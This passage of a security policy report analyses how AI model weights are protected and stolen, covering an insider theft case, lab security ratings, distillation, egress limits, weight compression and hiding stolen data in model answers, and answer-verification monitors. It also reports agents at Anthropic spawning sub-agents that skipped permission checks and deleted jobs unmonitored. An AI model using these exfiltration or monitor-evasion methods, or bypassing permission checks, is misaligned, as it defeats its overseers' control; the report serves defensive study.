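In late December someone outside the company told Google that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor event in Beijing. Google suspended his access, searched his past network activity and found the uploads, the earliest of which were 19 months old. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific". That may be harsh on the staff who had to sort through millions of events a day, but closing the case on 8 December is harder to defend,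 because by then Google had a specific reason to suspect Ding and already held the records it would search three weeks later.

Monitoring uploads was therefore the right control, but Google applied it badly. Counting uploads would have caught some of what the labels missed, because Ding sent 129 PDFs to a personal account on 21 May 2022 alone. A company can also routinely search a person's full history whenever it finds a suspicious transfer, and again when the person resigns. It can block uploads of the most sensitive material to personal accounts.

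Weights would be easier to monitor than Ding's documents because the files are much larger. Prosecutors said he took more than 14,000 pages. Even at a generous megabyte per page, that is about 14 gigabytes, a tenth the size of the largest LLaMA model at two bytes per parameter. But a patient engineer could send a model in small pieces, so a monitor would have to add up each person's transfers over months.

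The case is also mixed evidence for an integrated stack. Google had one security team and central logs but still missed the copying for a year and a half. Once it started looking, it could reconstruct what Ding had done within days. If he had worked across four institutions with separate logs, each might have seen only a few harmless-looking uploads, and an investigator would have needed all four to cooperate. This is an inference from a single company, but it suggests that a fragmented programme should agree in advance on who can search everyone's logs.

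### The outcome in court

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) mentioned more than 500 files, about half as many as the later version. In February 2025 prosecutors expanded the case to seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government or knowledge that the theft will do so. Ding's lawyers said he had taken personal notes to help him remember his work. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secrets to anyone, and an expert witness for the defence thought it implausible that someone could rebuild Google's system from them. In January 2026 the jury took less than three hours to convict him on all 14 counts.

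On 20 August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the other seven convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding had approached state-owned companies and applied to a government talent programme, but only later in 2023, after the uploads in question. Chhabria wrote that by then Ding had merely formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

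On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months and that Chhabria thought it too low for such a brazen theft. Prosecutors had sought nearly six years, according to *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026), while the defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported.

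Criminal law is therefore a weaker deterrent than the original charges implied. Each espionage count carried up to 15 years, but prosecutors have to prove what an insider knew about a foreign government at the time of the copying. Someone who takes weights first and looks for a buyer afterwards might face only the lesser charge. (The law calls Ding's conduct theft. If he had taken weights, it would count as leakage in the sense used for weights, because he had legitimate access to what he copied.)

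### Choosing controls for different insiders

Insiders have different motives, and a control that stops one may not stop another. The person who leaked LLaMA gave it away for free, Mensch described Mistral's leaker as an enthusiast, and Ding wanted to advance his career. Traceable copies and the threat of dismissal could plausibly deter all three. These measures would be less effective against an employee whom a foreign intelligence service has planted or whose family it is threatening.

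Letting people use a model without downloading its weights is the most useful control because it works regardless of the user's motive. A user who never has a copy of the weights cannot post them, sell them or hand them over under pressure. A national programme would still have to monitor the administrators of the machines that store the weights.

Strict limits on who received LLaMA would have shut out many of the academics whom Meta wanted to help, and constant checks on uploads can slow ordinary work and make staff resentful. Monitoring can also cast unfair suspicion on people. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative in 2022 after a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin, and a programme that watches people because of their nationality could easily repeat that mistake while overlooking everyone else. Rules based on what people copy and where they send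 it are fairer and probably more effective.

### Losses that stay hidden

All three losses came to light because someone went public. The LLaMA and Mistral leakers posted the weights publicly, and Ding described his plans on a stage in Beijing. If he had resigned without publicising them, Google might never have searched his old uploads. The known cases are therefore likely to over-represent idealists, enthusiasts and people who advertise what they have done, and to leave out most careful thieves.

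The three known cases can't be used to estimate how often insiders take weights, because the share of losses that becomes public is unknown. If one loss in ten becomes public, three cases would imply about 30 in total, and if one in a hundred does, about 300. The cases also can't be used to tell whether fragmented programmes lose more than integrated ones, because there is no count of the organisations that shared weights widely and lost nothing.

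A programme can get some idea of what its monitoring misses by asking a few trusted employees to try to copy a worthless file of the same size and format as its weights, without warning the security team. If the team caught five of 20 attempts, the programme would know that its monitoring had missed most of what those employees tried.

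## What OpenAI and Anthropic do to protect their weights

A government that uses the strongest closed models depends on the security of the companies that make them. OpenAI has delivered a model's weights to Los Alamos National Laboratory, for example, but a thief can still try to steal OpenAI's copy, however well the laboratory guards its own. The evidence about OpenAI's and Anthropic's security is direct but limited. Most comes from the companies themselves or from unnamed people who spoke to journalists, and none of it is a test of whether someone could get the weights out.

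### The December 2026 ratings

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. Its report relied on two people familiar with the matter, according to Proto Thema. Press accounts do not identify who carried out the assessments, or when. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

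The one person who spoke on the record was Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices. She told the newspaper that the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). She may have been relying on the same assessments, so her statement is not necessarily independent confirmation.

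If the rating is right, both companies can probably keep out most criminals, but a capable intelligence service that made a serious attempt might well succeed, because stopping even a leading state's standard operations requires SL4.

Neither company disputed the rating in its reported reply. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. According to ynet, OpenAI did not respond immediately, so this reply presumably came later. Anthropic said that it needed to invest more to defend against states, and that companies and governments had to work on the problem together. Its spokesperson added that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and strictly limited the use of its development computers.

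Anthropic had already conceded much of this in its August 2026 risk report. According to Free Press Journal, the company said its measures could not stop sophisticated insiders or government hackers with advanced techniques, and that no leading developer had met that standard. That makes the rating easier to believe, despite the anonymous sources.

### How Anthropic's controls work

Anthropic calls the protections for its more capable models ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. This is the company's own standard and is separate from RAND's SL3. Anthropic's May 2025 report on the standard described limits on outgoing data, approval by two people and control over the software on staff computers. Its February 2026 risk report listed ten controls, which are easiest to understand by following the steps of an attack.

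Criminals who trick an Anthropic engineer into entering a password on a fake login page can't log in with the password alone, because staff also need a hardware security key that works only with the genuine site. If the criminals steal a login token instead, Anthropic's systems reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations. Only devices that the company manages and has approved can log in to systems containing weights, and privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Taking over the engineer's laptop might work better, but the laptop runs only software that Anthropic has approved in advance.

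From there, they would still need a second employee to approve access to the weights. Anthropic also separates the more and less sensitive parts of its network to limit lateral movement. If the criminals reached the weights, they could not copy them to their own cloud storage, because technical controls block writing weights anywhere outside the company's perimeter. Limits on outgoing data would slow down a transfer of several terabytes, giving the central monitoring system more time to raise an alarm.

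These layers are sensible, and some resemble RAND's requirements for SL3. But Anthropic's list, unlike RAND's benchmark, contains no figures, so an outsider cannot tell whether 20 or 500 people at Anthropic may request access, or whether its data limits would delay a thief by days or by years. In the August report, the company also blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about the document on the security blog rud.is. Hiding weak points from attackers is reasonable, but it also prevents the public from judging how strong most of the controls are.

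ASL-3 also covers fewer attackers than SL3. Anthropic excludes state programmes that specifically target it, around ten other groups with similar abilities, and "sophisticated insiders". It defines these insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. That probably includes many of the engineers best placed to copy a model, whom RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop. Requiring a second person's approval would still hinder an engineer acting alone, but Anthropic does not claim that its controls would be enough to stop one. On this point, the company's own description places it below SL3, which fits the reported rating.

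### Weights on other companies' machines

Anthropic's stack is fragmented. In February 2026 customers could use its main Claude models directly from Anthropic or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A version for national security agencies ran on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. A cloud company can sell access to a model without holding its weights, but presumably at least the classified clouds have their own copies.

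According to rud.is, Anthropic wrote in August that its attack surface grows as it adds computing capacity from providers at different stages of developing their security. This supports the view that fragmentation increases the risk of theft, but it is the company's judgement of its own suppliers, not a measurement. Fast growth would probably strain security even with a single provider.

Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders also matters more when it uses outside clouds. A cloud company's technicians may maintain the machines that process the weights even if they have no permission to look at the weights themselves. Anthropic's definition does not specify whether an insider has to be its own employee. If the technicians count as insiders, its standard doesn't cover a large group of people whom it neither hired nor vetted. If they don't, its controls have to work against attackers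 with physical access to the hardware.

Limiting who may use a model does not necessarily limit how many copies of its weights exist. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only because of the model's hacking ability, while Fable 5 is available to the public with more extensive filters. The two have identical weights, so a thief who copied Fable 5 from one of the servers that run it for the public would also have Mythos 5.

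### Anthropic's security work in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers, staff were using large numbers of AI agents, and the company was adding infrastructure quickly. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict targets before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

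Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that contain model weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, made internal services verify each other's identity, and retired old configurations and shared services.

These changes suggest that Anthropic's security had been weaker than its earlier announcements implied. Anthropic had described limits on outgoing data in May 2025, but almost a year later at least some of its clusters evidently still allowed outgoing connections by default. Capping the speed of a transfer is different from blocking the connection, but someone who read only the 2025 description could easily have assumed that Anthropic did both.

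AI agents are a further problem because they can act with an employee's permissions. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic was not monitoring this activity and found out only because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. New controls would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks, but rud.is reports that monitoring still did not cover all employees or all work on sensitive clusters.

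Even where Anthropic monitors AI use, it often examines only a sample, which for some internal traffic was 0.2%. If the monitor picks requests at random at that rate, the chance that it examines at least one of an agent's 100 harmful requests is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. With 1,000 harmful requests, the chance is about 86%. An agent that slowly copied weights in many small steps would therefore probably have at least one request examined, but the monitor would still have to identify it as harmful.

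In February and March 2026, a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed. The exercise did not test whether a person could steal the weights.

In November, Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's training until January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues for slowing down enough to develop AI safely. He said that neither a security incident nor a credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security and related work, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number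 is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, and Amodei said it was typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry.

The most important change for weight security is probably Anthropic's set of highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. The company plans to move more research into similar environments and to replace outside software with its own, which Claude is helping to write. Both steps make the stack more integrated. Replacing outside software leaves attackers fewer suppliers to go through, but new code can have new flaws, and far fewer people outside the company will be looking for them.

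### What OpenAI has reportedly done

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had a policy called "information tenting", under which employees could work only on projects for which they had specific clearance. During the development of the o1 model, staff could discuss it in shared offices only with others who had approval. Capacity Media's *OpenAI tightens security after DeepSeek copy claims* adds that OpenAI kept important technology on offline computers, controlled access to its offices with fingerprint scans and required permission for outside connections. The company also tightened entry to its data centres and brought in security experts with military backgrounds, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

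OpenAI reportedly blocked outside connections by default about nine months before Anthropic began its own effort in April 2026, but the two measures may not be comparable, because OpenAI's applied to "internal systems" and Anthropic's to computing clusters. Tenting probably protects research ideas more than weights, since it limits what each employee knows. It protects weights only if the same clearances also control who can open the files.

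OpenAI was also spreading its computing over more sites at the time. It had agreed to lease 4.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity from Oracle at several US locations for $30 billion a year. Fingerprint scans at OpenAI's offices don't secure data centres that Oracle runs, so the protection of any weights there depends partly on Oracle's staff and on what the lease requires of them.

### Promises and descriptions

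Most of these practices are not commitments. The press accounts describe OpenAI's practices in 2025, not a public promise to continue them. Earlier editions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules, listed specific security controls that the company had to have in place. Anthropic has since dropped the lists as "overly rigid". The current standard instead sets a goal of strong protection against most attackers' attempts to steal weights, and the ten controls describe how the company pursues it.

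Anthropic reasonably argues that a fixed list of controls can go out of date, and that staff may spend their time satisfying it when a newer threat matters more. But if a company describes a practice without committing to it, it can later weaken that practice without breaking its word. A government that depends on a developer's security could therefore write the important controls into its contract and require the developer to report any change.

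Anthropic, followed by OpenAI, has made a firmer commitment to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the commitment but writes that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to hide. This openness conflicts with security, since every evaluator with an employee's access is another potential insider threat. The companies could resolve much of the conflict by letting evaluators inspect logs and test the controls without being able to copy weights.

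Someone needs to check a company's security controls, because they can fail without the company noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran its models without their biological-weapons filters for outside contractors who rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. A later review of stored conversations found no evidence of worrying misuse. The failure did not involve weights, but a monitor on outgoing data could similarly fail for months without anyone noticing.

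Contractors on the same platforms also exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models they were not supposed to use, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. It learned of the breach from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Google also learned the full extent of Ding's conduct only after an outside tip.

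### Laws and audits

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". The law now mostly requires them to publish what they do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

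Outsiders can hold a company to a framework it has published, but a developer can write one mainly to satisfy the law. Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own scaling policy. He takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". Anthropic may instead have wanted to keep its legal duties apart from its voluntary ones. Either way, a government should find out which document the company's engineers follow.

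The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter asks developers to write their own framework. METR (2025) published a sample framework based mainly on that chapter, with example wording and blank sections for developers to fill in, but warned that the sample may not fully adhere to the code. Such a template saves smaller companies a lot of work, but because anyone can borrow the wording, a well-written framework is weak evidence of good security.

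Politicians have applied less formal pressure. Representative Ro Khanna took up the issue in letters in autumn 2026, though a letter from one member of Congress can't compel a company to act. On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). They committed to internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. The accord creates no legal duties, but President Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

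The companies have since agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. But the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* reported, so two companies could both pass audits that examined very different things.

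The audits may also miss weight theft. The reported terms cover what models can do, whether they behave as intended and whether they break into other systems. Controls that keep a model off the internet also make it harder to send weights out, but an auditor could apparently fulfil the accord without asking how many copies of the weights exist or who can access them. The companies have not yet written their minimum standards, so they could still add those questions.

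### The cost in speed

According to Rosen, better protection would require the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and restrict what employees can see. These measures slow research because employees have to wait for approval to open some files, and engineers spend time fixing security flaws instead of improving models.

Anthropic's six-week delay allows a rough estimate of how much security a developer should get in return for a delay. Amodei put the gap between US and Chinese models at six to 12 months. If a theft by China would wipe out that whole lead, and the lead is all that matters, a six-week delay (about 1.4 months) is worthwhile when it cuts the chance of a theft by at least 1.4/12 to 1.4/6, or about 12 to 23 percentage points.

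That is a demanding target for six weeks' work, but the calculation probably makes the delay look worse than it is. Better security will also protect later models, and some of the time is going into alignment. A thief could also run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the harm from that does not depend on who is ahead. However, a thief still needs enough chips to use the weights, so a theft might not eliminate the whole lead.

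Leading US companies are often only a few months apart, so a six-week delay could make Anthropic lose its position. The United States would lose much less, because another American company could take the lead in the meantime. But that company's weights would then become the most attractive to steal, and they might be less well protected. This is a good reason to impose the same requirements on every leading developer. If only one company improves its security, that company alone is delayed, and the country gains only part of the benefit.

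### Copying a model through its answers

Keeping the weights secret does not stop distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. The imitator sends the stronger model a large number of questions and saves the replies. It then adjusts its own model's weights, θ, to make a quantity such as this one as small as possible:

L(θ) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

Here xᵢ is a question, yᵢ is the stronger model's answer, and p is the probability that the imitator's model assigns to that answer. The sum is small when the imitator's model assigns high probability to the stronger model's answers. The stronger model's weights do not appear in the formula, so the imitator does not need access to them.

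In 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of doing this to Claude with 28.8 million queries from nearly 25,000 accounts. This is an allegation by a competitor, and the figures measure Alibaba's alleged queries, not how much its models improved. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek in 2025 of copying its models, and in September 2026 Anthropic named DeepSeek and Moonshot among the Chinese laboratories it accused, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

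Campaigns of this kind are hard to spot because each account can look normal. The alleged Alibaba campaign averaged about 1,150 queries per account. If spread over three months, that would be about 13 a day, which an ordinary customer might send. The developer therefore has to find accounts that belong together, for example because they send similar queries or share payment details. Limits on outgoing data help little, since the service is meant to send answers to customers.

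Distillation usually gives an attacker less than stealing the weights does. A thief has the original model, whereas an imitator needs a reasonably good model to start from, has to pay to train it, and learns only what the original's answers reveal. But distillation can work with far fewer answers than Alibaba allegedly collected. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it yields roughly 10,000 transcripts and a real improvement on high-risk tasks such as coding, hacking or biology. Even at ten queries per transcript, the alleged 28.8 million queries would yield 288 times that many transcripts.

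Anthropic's main technical defence is to reveal less of how Claude works through a problem. It shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. When Fable 5 uses tools, it also writes short passages between steps, and a smaller model replaces most of these with briefer paraphrases. To test the defences, Anthropic trained other models on transcripts from its service. The defences clearly reduced what those models gained in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic, as quoted by rud.is, calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

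Better defences against distillation could make theft of the weights more likely. Anthropic recognises that stricter customer checks and less informative answers make it more expensive to copy a model through its public service, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

Distillation would also be harder to detect in a fragmented programme. If the 25,000 accounts had been divided evenly among four services with separate logs, each log would have contained about 6,000 accounts and seven million queries, and none would have shown the full scale. Anthropic wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days so that it can recognise misuse spread over many requests, but some customers insist that it keep nothing, and government agencies have particularly good reasons to do so. As of February 2026, Anthropic did not monitor how agencies used Claude on the classified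 clouds. Every user there had a security clearance, which reduces the risk, but if one began collecting answers in bulk, the agency would have to notice it without Anthropic's help.

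## How fast weights can leave a data centre: two studies

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a thief needs time to get them out of a guarded network unnoticed. Two studies help estimate how long. A January 2026 paper measured how far thieves could shrink a model before removing it, and a November 2025 paper tested a way to catch servers that hide stolen data in a model's answers. Both used real weights, but only from fairly small, open models. Neither studied an actual theft or a programme with several sites.

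### Limits on outgoing data

The time it takes to remove a model is its size, M, divided by the rate, R, at which data can leave unnoticed:

T = M / R

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a system in a given time, which limits R. Anthropic uses such limits. They can work even after an intruder has taken over every server in a data centre, as long as the intruder cannot change the limit. For example, if the only cable out of the building can carry no more than 10 gigabytes a day, the intruder cannot send out more than that.

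Ryan Greenblatt set out the idea in detail in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (February 2024). Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, put the chance that limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building at about 25%, and the chance that they would be a useful line of defence even if they couldn't guarantee that at about 60%.

The main difficulty is that a limit has to leave room for the model's ordinary answers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* guesses that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is also about a terabyte. A limit of a terabyte a day would therefore delay a thief by only about a day.

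A national programme with fewer users could set a much lower limit. If each person generates ten pages of text a day (about 30 kilobytes), a daily cap of 10 gigabytes is enough for some 330,000 people. But AI agents produce far more text. The same post estimates that a group of about 20 AI safety researchers, who use agents as well as other tools, receives 5 gigabytes a week. At that rate, the same cap would be enough for fewer than 300 people. A programme therefore has to measure its own traffic before choosing a limit, and again when its users take up new tools.

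Egress limits do little to protect small files. When a ministry adapts a public model to confidential records, the only secret part may be a set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, which can be as small as 10 to 200 megabytes. If a gigabyte of answers goes out each day, a thief could remove a 100-megabyte adapter in 2.4 hours.

Operators can tighten a limit on outgoing data by compressing the answers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, reduced chatbot answers to about 9% of their size by using a small language model to predict the text, since predictable words take fewer bits to store. A second copy of the small model, beyond the point where the limit applies, restores the text exactly. A service that sends out a terabyte a day could set its limit at 90 gigabytes a day and delay a thief by 11 days.

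The same paper tested a more extreme arrangement, in which a weaker model writes the answer and a stronger model sends out only ten yes-or-no replies to the weaker model's questions. On questions from a very hard exam that only the stronger model had answered correctly, this corrected 7.9% of the weaker model's answers. The weaker model corrected 6.5% when it replied to its own questions, so the stronger model's help made little difference.

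### How far a thief could shrink a model

Thieves can use compression too. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that an attacker has already broken into a server that answers users' questions and can read the unencrypted weights there. The attacker cannot enter the building. Because the operator inspects outgoing traffic, the attacker has to hide the stolen data in ordinary answers and collect it through user accounts. The paper estimates the time in days as:

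T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is again the model's size, and c is the fraction of that size left after compression. E is the amount of data the service sends each user per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. The paper's example is a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each, or 3.6 terabytes. The example sets N at 200,000, or 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users, and s at a tenth.

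Brown and colleagues' main contribution is to show how small c might be. Companies already compress models to a half or a quarter of their original size to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed model to work immediately. A thief might be able to compress it further, accepting a damaged model and repairing it with more training.

Brown and colleagues tried this on Qwen2-1.5B, an open Chinese model with 1.5 billion parameters. The original uses 16 bits per parameter and scores 56.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25%. They compressed it to 1.15 bits per parameter, about a fourteenth of its size, and it scored 54.9% after repair. At 0.58 bits it scored 48.4%. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. A model with random weights still scored no better than guessing after the same repair, so the compressed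 weights must have preserved most of the original's knowledge.

A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, lost much more. Its score fell from 70.5% to 65.5% at about three bits per parameter and to 48.5% at 1.5 bits. It also received only a twentieth as much repair training, which may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot confirm that.

The paper's summary mentions compression of 16 to 100 times with minimal loss. The lower figure is a fair approximation of the result for the small model, and Brown and Mazeika had already reported it in 2024 in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* The higher figure is much less certain. It depends on Llama-3-70B, whose weights stayed numerically close to the originals even at 0.1 bits per parameter, but Brown and colleagues did not fully test how well the compressed model worked.

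A defender should also check how many bits per parameter the model uses before compression. If a company already stores its model at four bits, compressing it to 1.15 bits makes it only about three and a half times smaller.

For its estimates of time, the paper assumes 32-fold compression. Its formula and inputs give these results:

| What each user receives per day | Time for the full model | Time after 32-fold compression |
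|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 190 days |
| The same text and one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of audio | 6 days | 4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

The paper's claim that compression cuts the time from months to days fits the service with text and images. But 32-fold compression is slightly stronger than any in the Qwen tests, where the small model lost eight percentage points at the strongest setting. At 14-fold compression, the small model lost less than two points, and a transfer of 118 days would take about eight.

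Adding one image a day speeds up the theft more than compression does, because an image contains about 50 times as much data as ten pages of text. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images and sound, so that a strict limit can apply to text alone.

The chance of catching the thief matters as much as the time the theft takes. The paper assumes that the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft each day. A thief copying the model from the text-only service would then have a 0.2% chance of finishing unnoticed without compression and an 83% chance with it. For the service with images, the chances are 89% without compression and almost 100% with it, so the defender would probably lose the model either way. If the daily chance of noticing were 5%, the thief's chances for the service with images would fall to 0.2% without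 compression and 83% with it.

These percentages are probably somewhat too favourable to the thief. The formula treats faster theft as no easier to notice, and it leaves out the computing work of compressing the model on the hacked servers, which could also attract attention.

Brown and colleagues also tested three defences. Training the weights to be harder to compress helped by only 3 to 10%. Another defence regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days do not fit together. They found that a thief could easily realign a single layer, but rebuilding the whole model at once was much harder.

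The most useful defence was a hidden watermark that records when and where a copy of a layer was in use. It took a tenth of a second to add and survived a modest amount of further training. It was not tested against deliberate removal, and heavy compression might also damage it. Each layer can have its own mark, so the marks could show that a thief had assembled a model from layers taken from several sites.

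### Checking answers by recomputing them

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to find hidden data in a model's text. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software uses a random number to choose one. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore get almost the same answer.

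In the proposed system, a gateway records every prompt, answer and seed. A separate server with its own copy of the model picks some of these records at random and recomputes them. It then flags tokens that the model would have been very unlikely to choose with that seed.

The match is imperfect because computers round their sums slightly differently from one run to the next. The researchers gave an OpenAI model the same prompt and seed 1,000 times and mapped where the answers diverged. About 95% of the points on this map had only one continuation. For a Llama model on their own machines, the figure was 99.8%.

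An intruder can still hide data at the few points where honest answers vary. The study calculates an upper limit on how much:

hidden bits ≤ Σ log₂ |Aₜ|

Aₜ is the set of tokens that the checker would accept at position t. If the checker would accept only one token, the intruder can hide nothing there, because log₂ 1 = 0. If it would accept two, the intruder can hide one bit. Without a checker, the intruder could use any token in the vocabulary, which allows about 16 bits per token.

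The team tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B, the checker left less than 0.5% of the space for hidden data. A one-terabyte model that could otherwise leave in a day would take more than 200 days. This limit applies to thieves who want to avoid every flag. A thief who does not mind getting caught can go faster, so the operator still needs an egress limit to gain time to react.

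The 200-day estimate also applies only if the thief cannot compress the model. Compressing it 14-fold would cut the time to about 14 days for an intruder who controls every answer that leaves the building. An intruder who can use only a small share of the answers, as Brown and colleagues assume, would need much longer.

Checking an answer takes less hardware time than writing it, because the model writes one token at a time but can check a finished answer in a single pass. For short texts, this uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently. The operator also needs to check only a sample. If 1% of messages contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 messages has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. If checking an answer costs a quarter as much as writing it, checking 1% of all answers would add only 0.25%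 to the computing bill.

False alarms may be a bigger burden than the computing. The paper gives their rate as below 1% in its summary but as 0.01% in its list of results. A million honest tokens would produce fewer than 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second. A security team could not investigate so many one by one, so it would have to look for users or machines with unusually many flags. Rinberg and colleagues leave open how best to combine the flags.

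The guarantee also depends on the operator preventing intruders from changing the records, influencing the seeds or predicting which answers the checker will pick. The checker, which holds another full copy of the weights, must stay secure too. It is fairly easy to isolate because it needs to send out only short verdicts, so its egress limit can be very low.

An agency that does not want a supplier recording its prompts and answers could run the checker itself, but it would have to guard the extra copy. The tests covered only text, so they do not show whether the checker would protect a service that sends images or sound from the same servers.

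### Several sites with the same weights

Keeping copies of a model at several sites can make it faster to steal. In an illustrative case, a site holds a one-terabyte model and limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day. An intruder who can use the whole allowance needs 100 days to remove the model, or 10 days after tenfold compression. If the intruder has reached ten sites with identical copies and separate limits, they can take a different tenth of the compressed model from each and finish in one day.

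Every site in this example stays within its limit, so none has an obvious reason to raise an alarm. Rinberg and colleagues describe the same danger on a larger scale, with 10,000 hacked servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights, or only 100 megabytes per server for a one-terabyte model.

A programme can add sites without making theft faster if it sets one limit for all the sites that hold the same weights and divides it among them according to demand. If ten sites share the users of one, each needs only a tenth of the traffic and can have a limit of one gigabyte a day. Stealing the compressed model through all ten would then take ten days again. Theft becomes faster when every site gets the full allowance, or keeps spare capacity in case another site fails. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues puts a physical limit on each weight enclave, so a developer with several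 enclaves would still have to add those limits up to find how fast the weights could leave.

Someone also has to monitor the total amount of data leaving all the sites. Suppose the theft has a 1% chance per day of being detected at each hacked site. The intruder then has about a 90% chance of escaping detection, whether they spend ten days at one site or one day at each of ten. But if the theft is detected, the programme has at most ten days to respond in the first case and less than a day in the second. The programme needs someone with the authority to cut off every site at once, because if only one site disconnects, the intruder can take the missing piece from the other nine. This is hard to arrange if the sites belong to different operators.

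Breaking into ten sites is normally harder than breaking into one, and each attempt is another chance to catch the intruder. Federation removes much of this protection if one stolen account works at every site. The most dangerous arrangement is therefore a federated programme whose sites hold the same weights but set and monitor their limits separately. This conclusion is based on arithmetic, and nobody has tested it on a real programme.

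### Other ways out

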